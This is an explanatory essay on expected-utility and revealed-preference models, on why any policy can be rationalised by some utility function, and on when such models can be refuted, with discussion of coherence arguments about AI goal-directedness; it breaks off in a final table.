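# Expected-utility models of counterfactual behaviour and what they show about goals

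## Utility functions, policies and counterfactual behaviour

An expected-utility model describes a system as if it gave every possible outcome a number, the outcome's utility, and always took the action with the highest average utility. Economists fit such models to shoppers, biologists to foraging animals, and AI researchers to robots and language models. The models turn a loose remark such as "it wants the cheese" into something one can calculate with. But with enough freedom in choosing the utilities, one can write down such a model for any behaviour. The main remedy is to also consider what the system would have done in situations that never arose.

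*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. A mouse that goes to whichever side has the cheese seems to be after it, while one that always goes right does not. The two behave identically when the cheese is on the right, so seeing a mouse walk right and eat the cheese does not show whether it was after the cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes up the same example and adds a mouse that wanders at random and seems to have no interest in cheese. It also raises the question of whether wanting cheese tomorrow still counts as wanting cheese, and the answer depends on what the utilities are assigned to.

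So most of the evidence about the mouse today concerns other days. Stating this precisely requires some decision theory and a little reinforcement learning formalism.

### Expected utility and where the numbers come from

To maximise expected utility, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines it, is to assign a value to each outcome and a probability to each outcome under each available action, and then always to choose the action with the highest average value. In symbols, the expected utility of an action A is

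EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. Suppose the mouse's nose is right four times in five, and let cheese have utility 1 and no cheese utility 0. Walking towards the smell then has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Walking away from it has 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. A mouse that maximises expected utility follows its nose.

The numbers 1 and 0 are arbitrary. If we replace them with 50 and 10, the two actions score 42 and 18, and the mouse makes the same choice. But the order of the outcomes alone is not enough to determine a choice, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose being wet has utility 0, being dry but burdened with an umbrella 5, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then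 scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should now leave it. Utilities must therefore reflect the size of the gaps between outcomes, and someone has to measure those gaps.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to assign utilities using lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters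 of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, or 4 if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5.

The theorem assumes a ranking of all lotteries over some finite set of outcomes, and four conditions on that ranking:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
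- Continuity: for any three options in order, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, that order survives when one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

A ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes whose expected value puts the lotteries in the same order. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the two ways the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

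The theorem derives the utility function from the ranking. The traveller need not have the number 3/4 in her head, and the theorem gives no reason to think that she computes anything. The modeller supplies the set of outcomes. An outcome could be where the mouse ends up, its position at each moment, or its entire route, and none of the four conditions favours one of these over another. The theorem also takes the probabilities as known, but the statistician Leonard Savage later proved a version that derives both the probabilities and the utilities from the chooser's preferences.

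### Preferences that no choice reveals

An observer cannot see how someone ranks lotteries and has to infer the ranking from her choices. If she picks one option while another is available, the observer infers that she ranks the first at least as high. Economists call this a revealed preference. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *is the weak axiom of revealed preference falsifiable* recounts that Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in answer to critics who attacked utility as a private, unobservable quantity. He wanted a theory of demand that rested on observable behaviour.

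How much this achieves is still disputed. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) identifies the core of the view as its strong version, on which preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The completeness condition is met automatically if preferences are patterns in choice and the agent always has to choose something, but it can fail if preferences are judgements, because the agent may not have made one.

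An observer who relies only on behaviour must still decide what the options were. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe an employer who receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and always takes the top one, whatever the files contain. Taking candidate A therefore only looks like a preference for A. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, which *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* repeats, a guest takes nothing rather than the last apple on the table, but may happily take an apple when there are two. This looks like a reversal unless "the last apple" and "an apple" count as different options. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the theory needs a limited amount of psychology to describe the options, but argues that preference itself can keep its behavioural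 meaning.

The behavioural reading is the natural starting point for a mouse or a computer program because it assumes nothing about an inner life. But it tells us less than the word "preference" suggests. Rubinstein and Salant point out that if we treat the chooser as a robot that receives a set of options and returns one of them, a ranking that fits its choices has no mental meaning and describes only a regularity in how its outputs depend on its inputs.

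Rubinstein and Salant define a choice function as a rule that gives the selected option for every set of options the individual might face. This creates a second difficulty, which makes counterfactual behaviour unavoidable, because the individual will actually face few of those sets. Ten dishes make 1,013 different menus of two or more, and a diner who eats one dinner shows their choice from only one. With lotteries, the number of options is infinite. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post on what such theorems imply for real agents, argues that the preferences in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are hypothetical, because its outcomes exclude one another and so nobody can watch an agent choose a lottery and receive its outcome more than once. Repeated trials do not fully solve this, because receiving one outcome can change how the agent values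 the rest. Someone who has just won a million dollars, for example, will probably care less about the next prize.

Some preferences could not show up in a choice even in principle. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, two players each pick a or b. Both prefer meeting at a to meeting at b, and prefer meeting at b to missing each other. The first player's choices can reveal that she wants to match the other player's move, but not that she prefers meeting at a to meeting at b, because she would have to control the other player's move to choose between those two outcomes. Savage's theorem requires a ranking of even stranger options, such as a stroll that leaves the walker miserable and wet whether or not it rains.

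### The policy and the observed path

A small grid makes it easy to count the gap between what an agent does and what the theory needs. A mouse starts on square 3 of a row of five squares numbered 1 to 5, and the cheese is on square 1 or square 5. The state consists of the mouse's square and the cheese's square, and the actions are left and right. The transitions, which give the next state for each state and action, move the mouse one square at a time, and the run ends when it reaches either end of the row. The reward is 1 for arriving at the cheese and 0 for every other move. A discount factor, say 0.9 per step, makes later rewards count for less. Walking straight to the cheese from the middle is therefore worth 0.9, while setting off the wrong way and then turning back is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

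Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the two-step version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the mouse does not know its position and smells only the direction of the cheese, which makes the process partially observable.

A policy is a rule that gives the mouse's action in every state. The mouse chooses between two actions in each of six states (three inner squares, two places for the cheese), so there are 2⁶ = 64 policies without randomness. The observed path is the sequence of states and actions that occurred. Suppose the cheese was on square 5 and the mouse walked from 3 to 4 to 5. The table compares that path with two policies that would both have produced it.

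| Mouse on square | Cheese on square | Observed path | Policy that follows the cheese | Policy that always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | no data | right | right |
| 3 | 5 | right | right | right |
| 4 | 5 | right | right | right |
| 2 | 1 | no data | left | right |
| 3 | 1 | no data | left | right |
| 4 | 1 | no data | left | right |

The path reveals two of the policy's six entries, so 16 of the 64 possible policies are consistent with it. Observing the same path again with the cheese on square 5 would not reduce that number.

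Policies can also involve chance. MacDermott and colleagues define a policy as a probability distribution over actions for each situation in which the agent decides, and one of their mice heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. Observing such a mouse once in a state is not enough to show what its policy is in that state, so the observer has to return to the state many times. Repeated observation is much easier with software, which an experimenter can reset and rerun from any state, than with a mouse that learns from each trial. It is impossible with a one-off historical decision.

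### Three different "what ifs"

"What would it have done otherwise?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different experiments.

The experimenter can change the input by putting the cheese on square 1 while keeping the same mouse and row of squares. The policy already specifies what the mouse would do in that case, and filling in the four blank entries of the table is this kind of test.

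She can instead change the environment so that the same actions have different effects. For example, she could install a moving floor that carries the mouse one square right whenever it steps left, and one square left whenever it steps right. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned how the floor works will step away from the cheese to reach it. A mouse with a fixed habit of stepping towards the smell will be carried away from the cheese. But so will a mouse that wants the cheese and hasn't noticed the floor, so failure is evidence that the mouse lacks the goal only if it had a fair chance to learn what its steps now do.

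The causal model that MacDermott and colleagues use for their mouse separates these two changes. It has three variables, the position of the cheese (S), the mouse's move (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T), and their joint probability is the product P(S) × P(D given S) × P(T given S and D). Placing the cheese by hand replaces the first factor, and rebuilding the floor replaces the last. The middle factor is the policy, and the six-entry table does not show whether the mouse would keep the same policy after the floor changes. If the table were enlarged to include the state of the floor as part of what the mouse perceives, the change of environment would become another change of input.

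The third "what if" concerns training. If the mouse had grown up in cages with cheese only ever on the right, it might have become an animal that always goes right. This is useful for understanding what a given upbringing tends to produce, but it describes a different mouse with a different policy and fills in none of the blank entries for this one. Similarly, what a neural network would have learned from other data is a separate question from what the trained network would do with another input.

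### What the description has to exclude

The claim that the mouse maximises expected utility is strong if utility means the discounted reward for reaching cheese. Exactly one of the 64 policies maximises that reward from every state, and a single wrong step in any of the six states would refute the claim. If the claim is only that the mouse maximises some utility function, no single observed path can count against it because, as AI Impacts points out, the function could rate whatever history actually happened above every other. If utility may depend on anything, no complete policy can count against this weaker claim either. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* starts from this point and argues that coherence theorems do not show that intelligent systems must pursue goals.

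Whether "it maximises expected utility" excludes any possible behaviour depends on which counterfactuals one has data for and on what the utility function is allowed to depend on. Whether passing such a test supports the claim that the system has a goal is a separate question. If the mouse is replaced with a ball, and the row is tilted so that everything on it rolls right, the ball goes right in all six states. It then maximises the discounted reward for arriving at square 5, which none of the other 63 policies does, but hardly anyone would say that the ball wants to be there.

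## Why every policy maximises some utility function

The ball's regular behaviour makes it easy to find a utility function for it, but regularity is not necessary. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described how to construct a utility function for any policy, however erratic or pointless.

### Copying the policy into the utility function

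The recipe starts from the complete policy, which gives the agent's action after every possible history. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. Shah then defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives this utility at every step. The original policy scores 1 each time, the maximum, while any other policy scores 0 whenever it acts differently. Over ten steps, the original policy scores 10, and a policy that departs from it three times scores 7.

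Shah takes the whole policy as given, so no data on counterfactual behaviour can make the recipe fail. An observer who has seen one run of the mouse knows two of the six entries in its policy table and can write a utility function that rewards those two moves. If she then tests the mouse in all six states, she can write one that rewards all six moves.

Summing the utilities can give the wrong result when the agent can affect how long a run lasts. A mouse that starts on square 3 and always goes right makes two moves and scores 2 before the run ends. A mouse that first steps left scores 0 for that move but then makes three moves to the right, for a total of 3, so the original policy is no longer the best. Subtracting 1 from every utility fixes this, because the original policy then scores 0 however long the run lasts, and each departure from it scores −1.

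Shah cites an earlier version of the idea from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper on training agents from human feedback. That version avoids the problem differently, by rewarding the agent only while its entire history belongs to a chosen set H. If H contains the histories in which the mouse has always gone right, one step left puts the mouse's history outside H permanently. The paper uses this construction to show that a suitable reward function exists for any achievable standard of good behaviour, but notes that the proof does not establish whether a trained model could represent the function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

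Shah discusses a deterministic world, in which each action leads to one known next state, but the recipe also works when outcomes are random. Suppose the floor is slippery and a mouse that steps right sometimes slides left. It will then encounter histories that it would not on a dry floor, but its policy already specifies an action for each of them, and that action is again the best one available. If the utility function subtracts a point for each departure from this policy, any policy's expected utility is minus its expected number of departures. The original policy scores 0, the maximum, whatever the probabilities are.

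The recipe fits comfortably within standard definitions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, assigns utility to complete trajectories, which record every state, observation and action over a fixed number of steps. Since a trajectory τ contains all the histories along the way, nothing in that definition rules out

u(τ) = the number of steps t at which the action in τ is the one the policy takes after history h at step t.

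The recipe works even for an agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose a diner takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No ranking of the three fruits fits these choices. But the history includes what was on offer, so the utility function can give 1 to an apple chosen over a banana and 0 to an apple chosen over a cherry. This removes the cycle, just as it removed the reversal in Sen's example of the last apple. To show that the diner's preferences over histories are inconsistent, we would have to offer her complete histories as options while somehow keeping the offer itself out of them. Shah accepts that the theorem still shows how someone with probabilistic beliefs and consistent preferences should choose, but he finds it "not very interesting" when the outcomes are entire histories.

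### Random policies and indifferent agents

The recipe requires a single action after each history, but the mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 chooses at random. Suppose moving towards the cheese has expected utility q and moving away has expected utility r, counting everything that follows. The mouse's expected utility is then 0.8q + 0.2r. Always moving towards the cheese is better if q is larger than r, and always moving away is better if r is larger. The random policy is optimal only if q and r are equal.

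The same holds for any number of actions. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) explains that expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so an optimal policy gives no probability to an inferior action. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) concludes that at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. A utility function can therefore make the 0.8 mouse a maximiser only by making it indifferent between its options, in which case a mouse that tosses a fair coin maximises the same function. To explain why the probability is 0.8, the modeller has to assign utility to the probabilities themselves or drop the assumption that the mouse maximises utility exactly.

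Indifference is a second explanation that fits every policy. If every outcome has the same utility, say 7, no policy can do better than any other, so all 64 deterministic policies for the mouse are optimal, as is every random one. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) lists this among the ways to rationalise a creature that merely twitches on the ground, since it may not care what happens.

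A constant function predicts nothing about the mouse, and Shah's function predicts every move only because somebody has already copied the moves into it. Requiring a deterministic policy to do strictly better than its rivals excludes the constant function but not Shah's. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes utilities unique except for their zero and unit, but it requires a ranking of every lottery. A policy gives only the top-ranked action after each history, so two such different functions can fit the same policy.

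### From "can be modelled as a maximiser" to "has goals"

Shah was responding to an argument about advanced AI that starts from coherence arguments. These hold that anyone who departs from expected-utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative never does worse and does better in at least one situation. For instance, if the diner above pays a little for each swap, she can trade a banana for an apple, the apple for a cherry and the cherry for a banana, and end up with the same fruit and less money. People should not expect to spot such mistakes in an agent much smarter than they are, so they should expect it to look like an expected-utility maximiser. Many then conclude that it will pursue goals, and that it will be dangerous if those goals are even slightly wrong.

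Shah offers three counterexamples:

- a robot that constantly twitches
- an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A"
- an agent that follows a table in which the action for each history was generated at random.

The entries in the table are random but fixed, so this agent, unlike the 0.8 mouse, has one action per history and the recipe applies in full. All three agents maximise a utility function, and nobody can trade them into a loss, but none of them seems to have a goal. The robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible, and it would do nothing to protect its battery. Every agent can be modelled as a maximiser, including those without goals, so being able to model an agent this way does not show that it has any.

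In response to the objection that these agents are not intelligent, Shah says that such an agent might contain an excellent model of the world that never affects what it does. He agrees that nobody would build one, but points out that this is an empirical claim about builders, not a consequence of any theorem. The recipe also applies to useful systems. For a strong chess engine, it yields a utility function that rewards each move for being the one the engine makes, regardless of whether it helps the engine win.

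The worry about slightly wrong goals also depends on a particular kind of utility function. If the function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, wrongly giving 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe is a small error with small consequences. Shah still expects goal-directed behaviour most of the time from a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

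In his 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted the argument's logic but thought it missed a connection. On his view, a system is goal-directed if modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. He imagines sending someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. One version prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world and searches for the behaviour that maximises a utility function which assigns 1 to whatever the twitches cause. The second is longer but predicts nothing more. But it is much easier to predict a chess program by asking what one would do to win than by working through its source code by hand.

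Fernandez also explains why the robot's utility function looks simpler than it is. The phrase "whatever the actual consequences are" hides all the detail. Specifying the function without referring to the robot would require an extremely detailed description of the world.

In the discussion below the post, Shah objected that this proves too much. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating the laptops as pursuing goals, but that gives them no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. A further reply was that having goals need not make something dangerous, since a mouse has goals too, and that the danger grows with the power of the optimiser described by the best model. Shah's objection therefore counts more against using the definition to argue for AI risk than against using it as an account of goals. It also shows that which model is "best" depends on who is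 predicting and what she knows.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes a different objection, that coherence arguments can change how probable a behaviour is even if they never make it impossible. She describes three ways this could happen: an agent may revise its own conflicting preferences, its designers or a selection process may revise them, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

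In one of her examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one for $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes mornings, which the original $5 membership did not. Some utility function fits these purchases perfectly. But if the program does prefer money to nothing, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it behaves.

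Grace expects such repairs to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one elaborate sequence of swaps. It will also waste less, as a car gets further when two drivers with different destinations stop taking turns driving. Grace presents these as plausible hypotheses and doesn't test them. She concedes that pressure towards coherence has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that it may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

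Levine likewise expects competition to eliminate agents that pay to trade in circles, and adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, encodes an explicit objective. But he warns that a trained agent often doesn't adopt that objective, especially when it is deployed in an environment unlike the one it was trained in.

Grace and Levine predict which systems will come into existence, and the recipe does not refute their predictions. But a prediction that systems will become maximisers is informative only if some behaviour would not count as maximising, so it requires a narrower class of utility functions than Shah allows.

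### Utility over states or over whole histories

One way to narrow the class of utility functions is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how it got there. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, a 2019 response to Shah, Richard Ngo compares two definitions of coherent behaviour that differ in this respect.

Under his trajectory definition, an outcome is a possible history of the entire universe. Utility may again depend on the whole history, so no series of choices can be incoherent. Under his state definition, an outcome is a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Each state has a fixed utility, and its total value is that utility plus the expected value of the best actions from then on. Behaviour is coherent if some assignment of utilities to states makes every choice the one with the highest expected value.

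Ngo illustrates the difference with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. By the trajectory definition she may simply like round trips. By the state definition she has made a mistake, provided that she could have stayed put at each stop. Write V(F), V(J) and V(B) for the total values of being in the three cities, and let c be the value of $50 to her. Her three payments imply

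V(J) − c ≥ V(F), V(B) − c ≥ V(J), and V(F) − c ≥ V(B).

Together these give V(F) − 3c ≥ V(F), which is impossible if she values money at all. The state definition therefore excludes some behaviour.

However, Ngo finds no theorem that favours states over trajectories, and restricting utility functions to states rules out some sensible goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single snapshot of the world that shows whether she succeeded. In an example that Ngo credits to Shah, a musician wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. People who care about following moral rules, and not only about results, also seem to care about trajectories.

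A deeper problem with the state definition is that the traveller never returns to the same state. She is a little older, may be sunburned, and remembers the trip. If F′ is San Francisco with those changes, her last payment shows only that V(F′) − c ≥ V(B), and the three inequalities now give V(F′) ≥ V(F) + 3c. So having made the trip is worth at least $150 to her, which the trajectory definition already allowed. If a state contains a complete record of the past, a utility function over states can depend on anything that a utility function over histories can, and Shah's recipe works again.

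Leaving memories out of the state doesn't solve this. As Ngo notes, an agent that leaves a good place to inspect a bad one and then comes back would look incoherent, even if it made the trip to learn something useful. In everyday life we ignore small differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call her inconsistent, although by then she remembers having refused. But no coherence theorem specifies which differences are small enough to ignore, and an agent could care enormously about one that we would ignore, such as a change in the exact pattern of static on a television.

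Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour and preferred the openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the post's overall argument. The result for trajectories holds regardless, because it follows from Shah's recipe under any definition of coherence. His doubts leave open how to describe states coarsely enough that a utility model rules out some behaviour, without ruling out goals that people actually have.

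If utility may depend on the whole history and the action, each new observation of what a deterministic agent would do adds an entry to the utility function and never contradicts an earlier one. Counterfactual behaviour can be evidence against the claim that the agent maximises a utility function only if the modeller restricts what utility may depend on, for example to the final state, or penalises complicated utility functions.

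## When a utility model can be refuted

Two choices are enough to refute a utility model if the modeller has fixed the outcomes in advance. In the best-known example, the French economist Maurice Allais asked people in 1953 about lotteries with very large prizes. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the table gives the prize under four lotteries, A to D. The chooser picks between A and B, and then separately between C and D.

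| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it guarantees a fortune, and D, because its prize is five times larger and a 10% chance feels much the same as an 11% chance. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a version with prizes of £2,400 and £2,500 in *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), and note that repeated experiments have found the same pattern.

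Let u be the utility of an amount of money. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1M) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

If she also prefers D to C, then 0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M),

which is the exact reverse. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

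A utility function can explain either choice alone. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning a million has utility 1, choosing A fits a utility of 1.05 for five million, and choosing D fits a utility of 2. But no single function fits both choices. Choosing both A and D also violates the independence condition. A and B give the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D, so those tickets should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so someone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

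### What may count as a different outcome

The derivation assumes that winning nothing in lottery B is the same outcome as winning nothing in lottery D. But someone who draws ticket 1 in B has thrown away a certain million, and she may regret it bitterly. Call her outcome "nothing after refusing a sure million" and give it its own utility, r. If u(0) = 0, u(1M) = 1, u(5M) = 2 and r = −10, the four lotteries score as follows:

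- A: 1
- B: 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.99
- C: 0.11
- D: 0.20

The chooser now maximises expected utility by taking A and D. The contradiction has gone because the model has one more outcome.

If a modeller may do this whenever a choice doesn't fit, she is back to Shah's construction. The philosopher John Broome, whose proposal Bradley and Stefánsson discuss, accepts that regret and fairness belong in the description of an outcome if they matter to the agent, but wants independent principles to limit such redescriptions. His rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The psychologist Amos Tversky likewise thought that one had to ask whether the regret in Allais's problem was legitimate, rather than take people's evaluations of outcomes as given and only check their choices for consistency.

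Bradley and Stefánsson think it can be. They discuss the Allais choices alongside a case from the economist Peter Diamond, in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney directly to either patient. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the coin toss has expected utility 0.5u(Ann) + 0.5u(Bob). An average of two numbers cannot be larger than both of them, so no utility function over those two outcomes ranks the coin toss strictly above both alternatives. Yet the preference seems reasonable, because the patient who loses the toss at least had a chance.

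In both cases, the value of what happens depends on what could have happened instead. Bradley and Stefánsson object to just labelling outcomes "fair", since that doesn't explain what makes them fair. They extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that an agent can assign value to combinations of facts and counterfactuals, such as "Bob got the kidney, but Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way". Agents with Allais's or Diamond's preferences then maximise a measure of value, though it isn't an expected utility in the standard sense. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility. They say their theory still rules out some preferences, because preferences over these combinations have to satisfy Jeffrey's axioms.

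Whether regret is rational matters less to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. She needs a rule for describing outcomes that she applies to every choice, including those she has not seen yet. The regret model can meet this standard. Dividing the inequality for A over B by 0.11, with r in place of u(0), gives

u(1M) > (10/11)u(5M) + (1/11)r.

So the regret model predicts that the same person will refuse to trade a sure million for a 10 in 11 chance of winning five million. If she accepts the trade, the regret model fails too, whatever utilities we choose. The modeller could rescue it by treating "nothing" in the new question as yet another separate outcome, but then no answer would ever have counted against the model.

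### A world in which only the ending matters

This kind of refutation does not require lotteries. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a blog post written partly in reply to the claim that any behaviour maximises something, proves a similar result for sequential decisions that involve no chance. In its model, the world has a finite number of states and runs for a fixed number of steps. Each action leads to one known next state, and the agent sees the current state and the time. Utility depends only on the final state.

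A constant utility function still makes every policy optimal, so the theorem excludes it. Under the theorem, some policies are not optimal for any other utility function. These are the policies whose choices require all final states to have equal utility.

Suppose that from some state the policy ends up in x although it could have reached y. This is optimal only if u(x) ≥ u(y). The policy is optimal from every state at every time exactly when u satisfies all such inequalities.

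If chains of these inequalities run from every final state to every other, only a constant utility function fits. Otherwise, there are two final states, x and y, such that no chain requires y to be at least as good as x. We can then assign utility 1 to x and to every state that some chain places at or above x, and 0 to all the others. This function isn't constant, because y gets 0. It also satisfies every inequality u(a) ≥ u(b) in the list. Such an inequality could fail only if b had utility 1 and a had 0, but if b has 1, the inequality places a at or above x, so a has 1 too.

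The simplest case has two states, A and B, and an agent that can either stay in its current state or move to the other. There are four possible rules for its last step.

| Rule | Starting from A | Starting from B | What optimality requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | ends in A | ends in A | u(A) ≥ u(B) |
| Always B | ends in B | ends in B | u(B) ≥ u(A) |
| Stay | ends in A | ends in B | u(A) = u(B) |
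| Swap | ends in B | ends in A | u(A) = u(B) |

"Always A" and "always B" fit a utility function that prefers one state to the other. "Stay" and "swap" fit only indifference.

With n states, all reachable from each other, the agent can reach any final state in its last step. It must therefore end in a state with the highest utility wherever it starts. If every state is the ending for some starting state, all states must have the highest utility and the function is constant. If the agent never ends in some state, we can give that state utility 0 and the others 1. The theorem therefore excludes only rules that send each starting state to a different ending. These are n! of the nⁿ possible rules, or 50% for n = 2, 22% for n = 3 and 9% for n = 4. The earlier steps don't affect this result because they cannot put any ending out of reach.

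With ten states, fewer than 0.04% of rules fail this test, so passing it shows little in a large, well-connected world. The modeller can make the test harder by forbidding ties. Then only the n rules that always lead to the same state pass, which is 4 of the 256 rules when n = 4.

A single observed path cannot refute a utility model here, since we can give utility 1 to the state where the path ended and 0 to the rest. If ties are allowed, the experimenter must start the agent from all n states to refute the model. After only n − 1 of them, there is still a state where the agent has never ended, and a function that gives 0 to that state and 1 to the rest fits.

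A useful test must also require utilities that differ between outcomes the agent could have chosen between. The mouse in the row of squares, for example, cannot move its cheese. A utility function that assigns 1 to every final state with the cheese on square 5, and 0 to every final state with the cheese on square 1, isn't constant, but it makes all the mouse's policies optimal.

"Stay" becomes optimal again if we allow a small penalty for each move, as for an agent that finds moving tiresome. If we allow arbitrary rewards at every step, any policy can be made optimal. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* therefore treats coherence as a claim about utility over some specified things, and suggests that this claim has content mainly when an agent acts now to influence something much later. An agent that fails the test may still be pursuing rewards that arrive sooner.

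A similar result holds if we require only that the agent always come within some small amount ε of the best achievable utility. "Stay" then implies that u(A) and u(B) differ by at most ε, so an agent with a strong preference between A and B still cannot follow it.

The proof depends on the agent knowing which state it is in. Suppose the agent wants to end in A, has a "stay" button and a "swap" button, and cannot tell whether it is in A or B. If it considers the two equally likely, either button gives it an even chance of ending in A, so always pressing "stay" is optimal. An observer who can see the state would wrongly infer from the table that the agent is indifferent. The post acknowledges that the proof fails when the agent is uncertain about the current state, whereas randomness in the effects of actions is easier to add. The post also gives the agent no memory apart from the state.

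### Testing a shopper's purchases

Economists can test utility models on real records of choice, where the outcomes are bundles of goods and the situations differ in their prices. The central result, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967, concerns a finite list of someone's purchases and their prices.

If a consumer bought bundle x when bundle y cost no more, her purchase reveals x to be at least as good as y. A chain of such purchases reveals the first bundle in the chain to be at least as good as the last. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed to be at least as good as y, directly or through a chain, then x was not cheaper than y when she bought y. Afriat's theorem states that her purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some non-satiated utility function makes each purchase the best she could afford. Non-satiated means that for any bundle, some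 slightly different bundle is better, which excludes constant functions.

Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a buyer takes 4 apples and 1 pear for 9. Later apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she takes 1 apple and 4 pears, again for 9. Each time, the bundle she didn't take would have cost only 6. Whichever of the two she prefers, she once paid more for the other, so no non-satiated utility function fits her choices.

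A pass-or-fail test is rather crude, since a careful shopper could fail it through one slip. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, the largest share of each budget that one can keep without a violation. An index of 1 means the purchases are fully consistent. If we cut both of the shopper's budgets from 9 to 6, the bundle she passed over is only just affordable each time. Her purchases then show a tie between the two bundles, which is consistent. Any larger budget brings the contradiction back, so her index is 6/9, or 2/3. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of waste, because she spends more than she needs to reach a given level of utility.

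GARP tests whether some utility function over bundles explains a set of choices. To test the narrower claim of expected utility, experimenters replace the two goods with payments in two states of the world and check whether a single function u, weighted by the probabilities of the states, explains every choice. The following three choices pass GARP but fail this test when the states are equally likely. They are a round-number version of a construction in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017).

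| Price of a unit in state 1 | Price of a unit in state 2 | Payments chosen | Payments also affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (4, 4) | (6, 3) |
| 2 | 1 | (6, 6) | (4, 10) |
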